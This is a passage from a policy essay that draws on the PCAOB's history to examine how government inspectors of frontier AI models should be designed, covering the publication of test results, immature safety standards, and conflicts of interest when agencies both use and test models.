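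Erica Williams's record at the PCAOB partly supports this view. The SEC backed her large fines, but her programme did not continue after that backing ended.

Designers can limit the problem by protecting the publication of test results more strongly than officials' jobs. If the law requires results to be published by a set date, an administration can still replace a director who uses bad tests, and outsiders can see whether the results change afterwards. Critics of a director with a fixed term could also use the published results as evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that safety claims should rest on evidence that others can verify. This applies equally to claims by inspectors and developers.

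### Where AI differs from auditing

The PCAOB mostly inspects auditors, who examine companies, whereas the American center and the British institute test AI models themselves. The PCAOB's history is therefore a closer guide to supervising private verifiers than to testing models. A body that tests models needs computing power and access to unreleased systems, which the PCAOB never needed.

Auditors had decades of accounting rules before the PCAOB was created in 2002. When its inspectors say that an auditor lacked enough evidence, they can point to a detailed standard. AI researchers still disagree about how to measure a model's dangerous abilities and how low a risk is low enough. Heavy fines for breaking vague rules would be unfair, and developers might respond by running only the tests that inspectors already accept. An AI inspection body might do better to publish inspection results first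 and add penalties as the standards become clearer.

Finally, the American government wants to use advanced models for cyber defence while also deciding how dangerous they are, and the June order gives the NSA a leading role in both. Officials who need a developer's help may go easy on it, and those in a dispute with a developer may be tempted to use an inspection against it. The SEC doesn't depend on audit firms to defend the country, so the PCAOB's record offers little guidance on this conflict. That is a good reason to keep at least one inspector out of buying or using the models it tests.
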